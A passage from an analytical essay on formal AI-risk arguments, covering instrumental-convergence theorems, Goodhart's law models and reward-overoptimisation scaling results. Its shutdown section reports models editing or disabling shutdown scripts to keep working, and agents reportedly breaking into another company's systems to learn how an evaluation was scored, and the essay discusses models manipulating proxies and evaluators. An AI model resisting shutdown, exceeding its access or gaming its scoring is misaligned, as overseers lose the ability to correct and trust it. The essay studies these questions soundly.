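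A café that sells tea and coffee is more powerful by inclusion than one that sells only tea. Among customers who prefer one drink to the other, half prefer coffee and choose the café with the larger menu. The other half would order tea in either café, so they are equally likely to choose either one. In total, 75% of these customers choose the larger menu, which is why convergence is strict but not absolute.

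Under interiority, every agent that prefers some outcome to another gains something. Suppose one position gives three outcomes an equal chance, and a second lets the agent move one percentage point of probability from any outcome to any other. An agent that values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0 would move it from the worst to the best, raising its expected utility by 0.01. Any agent with a preference among the outcomes would accept at least a tiny risk to get into the second position.

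These two definitions cover several items on Bostrom's list. If an agent could produce the same results as its own destruction by doing nothing, surviving gives it every lottery that dying does. Free information never removes a lottery, because an agent can ignore what it learns. Money and computing power might expand an agent's lotteries in every direction, though Tarsney admits that this takes quite a lot of idealisation. He also admits that real choices rarely satisfy either definition, because most options rule out something that another would have allowed.

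The permuted definitions rank more pairs of positions because they do not require the outcomes to be the same ones. A choice between coffee and juice offers a relabelled copy of a certainty of tea, and something more. If customers never value two drinks equally, two-thirds of them will take the choice. But Tarsney shows that a position can be more powerful by permuted inclusion without being more popular:

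| Option | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, then left | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, then right | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

If we swap the names of A and B, the lottery from going up becomes the lottery from going down and then left. Going down also offers an extra lottery, so it gives the agent more power. But an agent will go up if it prefers A to B and down if it prefers B to A, and the two preferences are equally likely.

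Permuted interiority restores strict convergence by requiring room around the relabelled copy, but it does not guarantee that an agent will choose the more flexible option. Suppose one option fixes an 80% chance of outcome C and 10% each for A and B. The other lets the agent choose any probabilities that give A at least 70%. A randomly chosen agent is more likely to take the flexible option, but an agent that wants only C takes the fixed one, because the flexible option gives C at most a 30% chance.

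### Two options that ignorance cannot rank

All four definitions leave some pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can both rank every pair of positions and be even weakly convergent.

His proof uses two positions, which are easiest to see with four outcomes. In the first, the agent chooses one outcome to remove and faces an equal chance of the other three. In the second, it chooses one outcome to raise to a probability of 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An easily pleased agent values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0, while a hard-to-please agent values one at 1 and the other three at 0.

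| | Remove one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased agent | 1 | 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 5/6 |
| Hard-to-please agent | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent removes the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent makes the one good outcome as likely as it can.

Tarsney's conditions allow a distribution that almost always produces agents very much like the easily pleased one, without favouring any outcome as the bad one. They also allow a distribution that almost always produces hard-to-please agents. These conditions alone therefore don't determine which position an agent is more likely to choose. Whether a definition ranks removal above or below boosting, it would be wrong about one of these populations, and a definition that ranks them equally would be wrong about both.

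Tarsney mentions a natural numerical measure, the highest probability that an agent can give to an event (any set of outcomes), averaged over all events. In this example, both positions score about 0.65. For any given agent, removal is better exactly when the agent's two middling outcomes are worth more in total than its best and worst outcomes. If every utility is an independent random number from 0 to 1, this happens half the time. One could break the tie by learning whether the agent finds most outcomes acceptable or disappointing, but this is a substantive fact about its goals.

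### Near-absolute power

An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty. It can get its favourite outcome, whatever that is, so it never has reason to prefer another position. Nobody could have absolute power in practice, but a small change to a lottery changes its expected utility only slightly, so near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

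Even here, agents have to weigh the risk. Suppose an agent can either keep its power to boost one outcome or gamble on absolute power, and that it values the outcome of a failed gamble at 0. The hard-to-please agent can get 1/2 without gambling, so it gambles if its chance of success is above 50%. The easily pleased agent can get 5/6 without gambling, so it gambles only if its chance is above 83%. If the easily pleased agent had the power to remove an outcome instead, it could already get 1 and would never gamble. An agent whose present prospects are worth 0.01 would gamble on anything better than a 1% chance.

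If many agents hold each other in check, they may all be unable to gain near-absolute power, and Tarsney thinks that convergence might then predict relatively little. His result also doesn't show that an agent will disempower anyone else. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each would accept whatever toppings another suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't give way, which is how most people picture a conflict with AI.

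Tarsney says he has only partly vindicated one premise in the argument that AI is dangerous. He does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals. Training might produce agents that dislike seeking power, or agents whose values are close enough to ours that their power would do no harm.

### What random desires favour

Gallow reaches a more sceptical conclusion with a similar method. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random, and asks which choices this makes more likely than chance. His outcomes are complete descriptions of how the world might go, including Sia's own choices. She might therefore dislike taking time off from her calculations even if the break would help her later. If every outcome records the choice that led to it, two different choices never share an outcome, so neither inclusion nor interiority can hold between them, and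 only the permuted definitions still could.

Gallow proves that, given any two plans, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. With three or more options, though, some can be more likely than others to be Sia's favorite, and he finds three biases.

- **Leaving less to chance.** A plan with many possible results averages over good and bad ones, so its expected utility is usually middling. A plan with a certain result is more often the best plan, and more often the worst. This result assumes that each possible world's value follows the same bell curve. In Gallow's illustration, Sia chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.
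- **Keeping her desires.** Suppose Sia can choose between *a* and *b* with her present desires, or adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. Keeping her desires lets her pick the better of two possible worlds, while changing them leads to a third. If the three values are independent draws from one distribution, she will keep her desires two times out of three.
- **Allowing more choices later.** Suppose Sia sees five prizes one at a time and must take one. Under the same assumption, the first prize is her favourite only 20% of the time, so she will wait 80% of the time.

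Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. Improving her own mind might leave more to chance, because Sia can't yet tell what a cleverer version of herself would choose. Preferring to have choices later is also different from preferring to stay alive. In Gallow's example, Sia can stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette, and she faces the same choice again whenever she survives. If there are at most ten rounds, she has eleven plans, because she can stop before any of the ten or play them all. Ten of those plans begin with pulling the trigger, so if Sia were equally likely to choose any of the eleven, she would probably start by risking her life.

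In an online discussion of the paper, one critic objected that Gallow's models omit the early moves that put an agent in a better position later. Instrumental convergence concerns those moves, so comparing complete plans does not test it. Suppose nine out of ten plans begin by developing better tools, and each of the ten is equally likely to be the best. Comparing the plans would show no bias, yet there is a 90% chance that the best one begins with better tools. Gallow replied that his results covered every decision, including the one the critic described, and that two biases would oppose each other there. More plans might begin with better technology, but those plans might also leave more to chance. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

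The critic then described a case where neither bias applies, because better technology only makes each action's effects larger, without changing the number of available actions or their predictability. In a simple version, an agent can go one mile in any of eight directions, or first acquire a car at no cost and go a hundred miles in any of eight directions. If the values of all sixteen places are independent, the car makes no difference. But places next to each other are usually about equally good, so the eight nearby places amount to roughly one draw from the distribution, while the eight distant places, which are far apart, amount to eight. The best place overall will be a distant one about eight times in nine, so most agents will take the car.

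I think this is the right criticism of Gallow's independence assumption, and it works by adding information about goals. Agents that value similar worlds similarly have more reason to extend their reach than agents with wholly arbitrary desires. This doesn't imply that they would try to take over the world, because the car example assumes the agent gets the car without giving anything up.

### Three challenges from Thorstad

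Thorstad argues that the theorems of Turner and colleagues do not support the conclusion people want from them. He raises three challenges. (In a working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he listed five for the leading theorems in general.)

One objection is that the theorems address the wrong premise. They concern whether an agent would resist shutdown, which matters mainly if the agent is already doing something terrible and people want to stop it. They do not show that it would do something terrible. An agent that wants to save whales can also save more of them by staying on. Defenders can accept this and still care about the result, because operators rely on being able to switch off a system that malfunctions, even if it isn't doing anything terrible.

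Thorstad also objects that the danger, as the theorems describe it, would be easy to remove. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If the robot that could end up in the kitchen, in the garden or switched off had 98 dream states in place of "off", it would have 100 possible end states. If these all have different rewards, the best one is in Dreamland under 98% of the possible ways to assign those rewards. By the reasoning that made most robots avoid shutdown, most robots would now enter Dreamland.

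If that prediction is right, developers could make AI safe by building Dreamlands. If it is wrong, the reason is probably that a sophisticated agent would see all those states as similar and value them about equally. In that case, we can infer little about what agents will do from the number of states in a model, including the original one. The theorem is true of both models, but an analyst can reverse its apparent prediction by redescribing what happens after shutdown.

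A defender could say that a useful agent's goals will concern the outside world, where counting sheep achieves nothing. This is a reasonable answer, but it relies on an assumption about the agent's goals, and the aim was to predict behaviour without one.

Thorstad's last challenge is that reassigned rewards don't influence an agent that doesn't have them. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to assign these values to the four acts, 18 make a crime the best option. It doesn't follow that this person had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, because their upbringing made some values much more likely than others. Thorstad expects training to do the same for a superintelligent AI, even if the training is far from perfect.

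These challenges lie behind his complaint that arguments for power-seeking assume too little, which he puts under the heading "Nothing from nothing".

The best reply is *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), in which Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár consider only the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. They assume that the agent has learned one of these goals and prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that it is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces the choice in a new situation. This is an improvement because the count no longer includes goals that training would have eliminated. But many goals can fit the same training record, and the result still depends on how likely training is to produce each of them. In the addition example, many functions also fitted the training sums, and the network reliably learned an unusual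 one.

### Tests of shutdown resistance

Researchers can now observe whether AI systems resist shutdown. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, gave language models simple maths problems to work through on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for another problem. Some models edited or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. In an early set of tests, OpenAI's o3 model prevented the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs even though it had been told to allow it. In later and much larger tests, the rate of interference reached 97% for one combination of model and prompt, while other models hardly ever interfered.

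The rate depended heavily on how clear the instruction to allow shutdown was, and on whether the prompt made shutdown sound like a threat to the model's survival. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed a less alarming explanation. The models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and might have thought that finishing came first. When the researchers stated plainly that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped interfering. This is strong evidence that confusion explains much of those models' behaviour. Confusion is less convincing as an explanation of every case, because Palisade found that some models interfered even after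 being explicitly told not to.

Habit could produce the same behaviour. Developers reward models in training for completing tasks, and a model that often succeeded by getting round obstacles might treat a shutdown script as another obstacle, without working out that staying on would help it achieve a goal. Or a model might be imitating the many stories in its training data about computers that refuse to be switched off.

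There is also evidence from outside such tests. OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the evaluation was scored.

### Predicted, allowed or not addressed

The informal thesis deserves some credit. Long before anyone could run these tests, Omohundro and Bostrom expected that an agent with an ordinary task might resist shutdown so that it can finish the task. If some of the models that disabled the script did so to finish their maths problems, that is roughly what they predicted, although they didn't predict how often it would happen.

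Strictly speaking, the theorems did not predict any of the results. Turner and colleagues proved theorems about optimal policies across all possible assignments of reward, and Tarsney about expected-utility maximisers with random goals. The models in these tests were not optimal, and their goals were not random. Each model had been through long training, and someone had just told it what to do.

The theorems are consistent with everything that Palisade and the DeepMind researchers saw. A rate of 97% fits a tendency to avoid shutdown. A rate of 7% also fits, because a particular model may have one of the less common goals, and so does a rate of zero once the instructions are clear. A handful of models whose goals came from similar training cannot refute a claim about most possible goals.

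The theorems do not help with other findings. They do not include prompts, so no one could have used them to predict that moving an instruction from one message to another would change the rate. They also do not address why agents would break into another company's systems to learn about a scoring method. This could be classed afterwards as seeking information, which some theorists count as a convergent goal, but the same theorists could also have accounted for agents that simply took the test.

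Adding an assumption about the model's goal gives a more definite prediction. Suppose its only goal is to finish five maths problems. It then has a reason to disable a shutdown script that would run after the third problem, but not one that would run after the fifth. If it interferes equally often in both cases, it is not resisting shutdown to finish its task, and habit or a goal of self-preservation becomes a more plausible explanation. An experimenter could run this test in an afternoon, but would first have to specify the model's goal.

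## How Goodhart's law gains force as assumptions are added

An added assumption about a model's goal would make predictions about shutdown easier to test. Researchers have gone much further in adding assumptions to Goodhart's law. In 2018 they had little more than a list of causes. Since then they have modeled the error in a proxy and the task an agent faces, and they have measured what happens when people train language models on proxies. We can therefore see what each assumption let them conclude.

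### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures by mechanism:

- In a regressional failure, selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors, as in the earlier example of systems that have to pass a threshold.
- In an extremal failure, very high scores occur in unusual conditions, where the proxy no longer relates to the goal as it used to. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for.
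- In a causal failure, acting on the proxy changes its relation to the goal. Somebody who finds a windy valley and fills it with windmills slows the wind.
- In an adversarial failure, someone with different goals exploits the proxy. According to a story from colonial India, officials paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward.

This list assumes only that somebody chooses things by an imperfect score, so it applies to schools and governments as well as neural networks. It can also help people choose a remedy. Averaging a student's marks over several exams reduces the effect of luck, for example, but does little about a student who cheats in all of them.

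The toy models that come with the list leave the important quantities open. One model of extremal failure relates the goal *G* to the metric *M* like this:

$$G = \begin{cases} M + x & \text{if } M \le a \\ M + y & \text{if } M > a \end{cases}$$

The model doesn't determine *a* or require *y* to be smaller than *x*. If *y* is larger, pushing the metric past *a* makes things better than expected. People can use the taxonomy to identify how a proxy can fail, but not to predict when it will fail or how badly.

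### A model of the error

Manheim and Garrabrant say that regressional failure is unavoidable, because any inexact metric will diverge from the goal at the extremes. Whether this does harm depends on the errors. In the earlier model, the proxy score *U* is the true value *V* plus an independent error *X*, and people keep only the candidates with a high *U*.

If *V* and *X* both follow normal distributions centred on zero, then

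$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}\,u$$

With equal variances, the expected true value is half the score, so a candidate who scores 2 is worth 1 on average, and one who scores 10 is worth 5. These scores are too high on average, but a higher score always means a higher expected true value. This is because extreme values of a normal distribution are so rare. If both variances are 1, a score of 10 is about 72 billion times more likely to come from a true value of 5 and an error of 5 than from a true value of 0 and an error of 10.

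The result changes completely if the errors have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that huge errors are only somewhat rarer than large ones. Suppose half of all candidates are good, with a true value of 1, and half are worthless, with a true value of 0. The table shows what share of the candidates scoring above a threshold are good under three kinds of error. The normal errors have a variance of 1, the exponential errors exceed *x* with probability *e*⁻ˣ, and the power-law errors exceed *x* with probability 1/*x*³ for *x* ≥ 1.

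| Threshold | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 73% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 77% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 11 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 57% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

With power-law errors, mild selection works very well, but strong selection is nearly useless. To score above 11, a worthless candidate needs an error above 11, which has a probability of 1 in 1,331. A good candidate needs an error above 10, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000, so being good raises the chance of passing only slightly. As the threshold rises, the share of good candidates falls back toward 50%, the share someone would get by ignoring the scores.

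*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, where further optimisation becomes useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. Exponentially distributed errors in the proxy produce the weak form when the goal is bounded, and power-law errors produce the strong form. If true values also follow a power law, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. When the tail of the errors is sufficiently thinner, the highest scores mostly belong to excellent candidates, so the proxy remains good.

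They also estimate how selective people can safely be when the goal is bounded and errors follow a power law. If the proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, people should keep at least about the top 49% of candidates. At 0.99 they can go down to the top 14%, and choosing the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These strict limits depend heavily on the goal being bounded. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical examples, true values also follow a power law, and harm begins only when people select about the best one in four million. With the same correlation, the rule for bounded goals would have set the limit at about one in 256. Correlation alone therefore doesn't determine how selective people can safely be.

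### When errors depend on the true value

Independence between the goal and the error is hard to believe in the cases that matter most for AI safety. An expert who rates research proposals may make small, random mistakes about honest ones. But an AI could write a proposal to manipulate the expert, and the proposal's flaws would then cause a large error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang accept that the goal and the error are probably not independent when someone deploys an algorithm in a complex environment, so most of their theorems would not apply.

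El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate the problem with a simulated recommender whose user comes to like whatever the recommender has already shown. Its developer underestimates this effect, and tests 100,000 settings of the recommender on a simulated user who is too hard to influence. Across these settings, the developer's measure has a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. But the setting with the highest measured score has a true value of 986, less than 2% of the best setting's 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard such a simple simulation as compelling evidence about real recommenders, but it shows that choosing the setting with the highest measured score can be disastrous even when the measure correlates well with the true goal.

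When the error depends on the goal, optimisation can produce worse results than no optimisation. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has a slightly heavier tail when the goal's value is low. As optimisation gets stronger, the highest scores come increasingly from terrible outcomes, and the expected value of the goal falls without limit.

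Requiring light tails isn't enough either. Suppose true values are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and errors are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Candidates who score above 10 have an average true value of about 2.1, and this average rises without limit as the threshold increases. Now suppose we remove the errors for candidates whose true value is more than 1 away from the mean. No error has become larger, and the best candidates' scores are now exactly right. Yet the average true value of those who score above 10 drops to about 0.6, and it approaches but never exceeds 1 as the threshold increases. The best candidates no longer have the large positive errors that helped them reach the threshold, so nearly everyone above it is a mediocre candidate who still has one.

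In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) try to drop the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. They first consider a goal and an error that are jointly normal but correlated. If the goal varies more than the error, its expected value still rises without limit as people select for higher proxy scores. They call this case benign because the goal keeps improving even though its correlation with the proxy disappears among the selected candidates.

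Joint normality can replace independence, but it is a strong assumption and also a doubtful one. It means that the goal's average value follows the same straight line at every proxy score, so it rules out the extremal failures in the taxonomy.

In their other case, the goal is light-tailed, the errors are heavy-tailed, and large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. Selecting for high scores then drives the goal to its minimum. It gets there faster when the errors have a lighter tail, the opposite of what happens with independent errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe their results as free of the independence assumption, but they prove them for two particular kinds of dependence and don't cover heavy-tailed goals. Their workshop paper gives evidence that the type of dependence matters, but not a general theory of it.

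### Scarce resources

A model of the errors doesn't explain why optimisation would lead to places where the proxy fails. One explanation is that people measure only some of the things they care about, and an optimiser takes resources from the rest. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a model of this kind that Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. In their model, a state of the world is a list of features, each of which is good and takes resources to provide, and the proxy omits some of them. Maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level.

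In Neth's example, people care equally about happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*, but can only measure happiness. Their resources allow any combination with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximising happiness gives about 4.25 units of it and no beauty. This leaves them worse off if they began with 3 units of each, for a total of 6, but slightly better off if they began with 2 of each, for a total of 4.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a condition under which optimising a proxy eventually does arbitrarily great harm. Neth objects that this is true only if the features the proxy neglects can fall low enough, which may not be possible. The condition also excludes any utility function with a lower bound, although proxies can plainly fail in those cases too. Neth adds that predicting how quickly the harm occurs requires substantive assumptions about the path optimisation takes.

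*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also considers how capable the agent is. It proves that, under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximising a proxy unless people specify the proxy in astronomical detail. But if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, some proxy with very little detail would make things better than they are now. This is more encouraging than the extinction-level versions of the law discussed earlier, though developers would still need to find out how limited the capabilities must be.

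### Stopping at the fence

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a stopping point backed by a proof. They assume a Markov decision process, the type of model with states and actions that Turner and colleagues used for their power-seeking theorems, and a limit on how much the proxy reward differs from the true one. Earlier work by Joar Skalse and others had shown that without such a limit, no useful proxy is guaranteed to avoid this kind of failure.

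Karwowski and colleagues represent policies as points and rewards as directions. For each policy, they list how often the agent takes each action in each state, counting later visits less. A policy's total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. The possible lists form a shape with flat sides, because the environment limits how often an agent can visit each state. Optimising a reward means moving as far as possible in its direction without leaving the shape. They measure how different two reward functions are by the angle between their directions, after removing differences that cannot affect how policies rank. If the angle is zero, the two functions rank all policies in the same order.

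A walker wants to go north but has a compass that points 60° east of north. In an open field, each kilometre along the compass bearing takes the walker half a kilometre north. Then the walker reaches a fence that runs 20° south of east. Each kilometre along the fence still takes the walker 0.64 kilometres in the compass's direction, but it also takes them 0.34 kilometres south. True reward rises and then falls in the same way when optimisation reaches the edge of what is possible and has to turn.

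A walker who knows that the compass is wrong by at most θ, but not in which direction, can work out when to stop. If the path makes an angle φ with the compass bearing, it makes an angle of φ + θ with the true direction in the worst case. The walker is certain to be making progress only if this is less than 90°, which means that cos φ must be greater than sin θ. And cos φ is just the compass progress per kilometre, which the walker can measure. The corresponding rule for an agent is to stop at the first step where

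$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1}) - J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1 \rVert$$

Here *J*₁ is the total proxy reward of a policy π, η is the policy's list of frequencies, and the last term is the length of the proxy reward's vector. The walker should stop at the fence if the possible error is 60° (sin θ = 0.87), but can safely carry on if it is 30° (sin θ = 0.5).

The rule is pessimistic. If the compass was wrong by 60° the other way, the fence led almost exactly in the right direction, and the walker lost progress by stopping. Karwowski and colleagues measured this loss in small artificial environments such as grids, trees and random networks of states. True reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. They recommend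 the rule when avoiding a fall is essential.

If the true angle is larger than θ, the guarantee fails and the result can be as bad as if nobody had used the rule. The other main assumption, that proxy gains per unit of distance shrink as optimisation continues, is less risky, because violating it only makes the rule stop at a worse place. Developers might estimate the angle by paying experts to judge a sample of behaviour, but they would also need the frequencies, which are hard to calculate for large systems. For a language model, a complete list of them would need entries for every text the model could encounter.

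This result doesn't involve the agent's internals or independent errors. The assumptions used from the taxonomy to the stopping rule therefore don't form a single nested sequence. The model with independent normal errors is a special case of regressional failure, but the angle bound doesn't imply that errors are independent or normal.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Developers can use an angle bound to decide when to stop optimising, but it doesn't predict the shape of the curve for a real language model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured that shape on models from the GPT-3 family. They needed thousands of judgments of true quality, which would have been too expensive to get from people, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They called its score the gold reward, trained smaller proxy models to imitate its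 preferences, and then optimised against the proxies.

They measured how far optimisation had moved the language model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities it gives to its answers before and after. One of their methods was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The KL divergence is then log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* as the square root of the divergence, they fitted these curves to the gold reward:

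$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The second curve is for reinforcement learning. The coefficients α and β depend on things like the proxy model's size and the amount of its training data. If α = 1 and β = 0.25 in best-of-*n* sampling, for example, gold reward peaks at *d* = 2, when the model writes about 147 answers to each prompt. It falls back to its starting level at *d* = 4, but reaching that distance takes 24 million answers per prompt. Someone using this method could therefore go well past the peak before doing worse than with no optimisation.

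Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it predicted the results well when they tested it with up to 60,000. Nothing in the taxonomy or the power-seeking theorems makes a prediction that could so easily have failed. They also found that proxies with more parameters or more training data were more robust to optimization. A penalty on KL divergence worked like stopping early and didn't measurably improve the gold reward available at a given KL distance.

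These are historical results about small models, and the largest proxy had 3 billion parameters. The gold reward was also a model's score, so the experiments couldn't detect any difference between that score and what people want.

### Newer models and methods

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula from reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in *d* did about as well, so the evidence supports a rise and fall more strongly than it supports this particular formula.

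Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to the original set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies from the Qwen3 family. They wanted to know how the amount of preference data limits what optimisation can achieve, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe cleanly. They model gold rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that the improvement over the original model is roughly at most

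$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(pM)\}}$$

where *K* is the permitted KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data, and *p* is the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Developers should therefore let *K* grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. More data helps, but very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this ceiling by only about 40% if *p* is 1.

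In the experiments, the best gold reward for each amount of data closely followed the predicted square root of log *M*. For the smallest proxy, this fit explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a straight line in *M*, but log *M* without the square root explained 99.0%, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the two. The square root fit significantly better than log *M* for the larger proxies when the preference data contained no noise. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested human preferences or full policy training.

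Their proof uses normal distributions, so it leaves the question about tails open. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that limiting KL divergence can fail completely if proxy rewards have heavy tails. Suppose a model originally gives some absurd answer once in ten billion times, and the proxy gives that answer an enormous score. A new policy that gives the answer 1% of the time has a KL divergence from the original model of only about 0.17, because the divergence is an average and the probabilities of the other answers hardly change. The average proxy reward can still rise greatly.

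Zhang and colleagues recommend limiting the Rényi divergence instead, which responds much more strongly when individual answers become far more likely. In this example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 13.8. Quantilizers, agents that choose at random from the better part of a set of ordinary options, also restrict how much more likely any one option can become. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting the Rényi divergence keeps rewards finite under conditions where the KL limit does not. The limit also brought proxy and gold rewards closer together in experiments where they deliberately created heavy tails or attacked the reward model. Theorists had worked out the tail conditions with no particular architecture in mind, and this work puts them to practical use.

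Optimizing a proxy doesn't always raise the true reward, even at first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes training a legal-reasoning model on a proxy that rewarded surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the smoothed proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed close to zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. Stopping early can't help with a proxy like this, because there is no earlier gain in true reward to preserve.

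### What the taxonomy contributed

Nearly all of this work cites Manheim and Garrabrant, but the extent to which it uses their four-category taxonomy varies widely. Aouad and colleagues cite them when defining over-optimisation, but their proof does not depend on the categories. Karwowski and colleagues derive their stopping rule from the geometry of linear programming, independently of the taxonomy.

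The work on tails is more closely connected to the taxonomy. Manheim and Garrabrant had already modeled regressional failure as a goal plus normal noise, and later theorists kept the sum but changed the distribution of the noise. However, statisticians had long used models with added noise, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang say they are the first to connect Goodhart's law mathematically with the tails of the error. The taxonomy may have helped people see regressional failure as a separate problem worth solving, but the result came from the new assumption about the noise.

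Gao and colleagues used the taxonomy the most. They chose their formulas by trying different curves on the data, then used the taxonomy to interpret the results. They showed that if regressional failure with normal noise were the only problem, gold reward would keep rising with the proxy. Instead it fell, and they attribute most of the fall to extremal failure, which occurs when the proxy scores answers unlike those it was trained on. They connect extremal failure with the coefficient β and regressional failure with α. In their formula for retraining the proxy during optimisation, fresh data reduces the loss from β but leaves the α term unchanged. This distinction is useful, but it would follow from the formula whatever the two terms were called.

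Adversarial failures, in which a model deliberately manipulates a proxy, may turn out to be the most important category. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022) reports no such failures and explains that none were expected because its models were too weak. It also warns that its fitted curves might break down once models are capable of this manipulation. Developers can no longer assume that models are too weak, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, apparently to learn how an evaluation was scored. The taxonomy identified this kind of failure before there was any data on it, which a fitted curve could not have done.

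### What would fail on a new kind of system

If developers replaced language models with something quite different in the 2030s, the fitted coefficients would be the first results to stop applying, since they already change with the size of the proxy and the amount of data. The curves might still fit with new coefficients, as they did when researchers moved to direct training on preferences, but researchers would have to measure again before relying on them. The ceiling that Aouad and colleagues proved would still hold wherever its assumptions did. Those assumptions include normally distributed rewards, and a new system might well violate them.

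The stopping rule would apply to any agent in a Markov decision process, whatever it was made of. It would fail if the angle bound was wrong, and an old estimate of the angle might be far too optimistic for a capable system that found new ways to satisfy the proxy. The tail theorems would also remain true, but to use them, people would need to know how often the new system's proxy makes errors larger than any they have seen, and how those errors depend on the true value. They can't learn this from ordinary examples alone, because the dangerous errors hardly ever occur until somebody optimises for them.

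The taxonomy would need the least revision. People could use it on the first day to ask whether the new system's scores partly reflect luck, whether training will take it into unfamiliar conditions, and whether it has any reason to deceive its evaluators, though they would have to take measurements to answer these questions.

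## What it takes to get a guarantee

A guarantee is a proved bound on bad behaviour that holds whenever its stated assumptions hold. Neither the bound from 10,000 clean trials nor the early-stopping rule for proxies needs an assumption about a system's architecture. Both count against the view of critics of assumption-light formalisms, who doubt that weak assumptions can produce a guarantee. But the bound requires testers to know that deployment will resemble the trials, and the rule requires developers to know roughly how wrong the proxy is. Theorists can often assume less when proving that a guarantee is impossible.

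### Why impossibility is easier to prove

A theorist has to cover every case the assumptions allow to prove that a method always works, but needs only one counterexample to prove that it doesn't. Dropping an assumption lets in more cases, which makes guarantees harder to prove and counterexamples easier to find.

If one set of assumptions, A, entails another, B, then A supports every guarantee that B supports. Impossibility results carry over in the opposite direction. If A is not enough to guarantee safety, then B isn't either, because any counterexample that satisfies A also satisfies B. An impossibility result is therefore most informative when the theorist makes strong assumptions in favor of safety and still finds a counterexample.

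Even then, the counterexample shows only that those assumptions are insufficient. It may be rare, or one more assumption may exclude it. For example, a test that misses one faulty part in a million can't guarantee that the next part it passes is sound, but it may still be reliable enough for a factory to use.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

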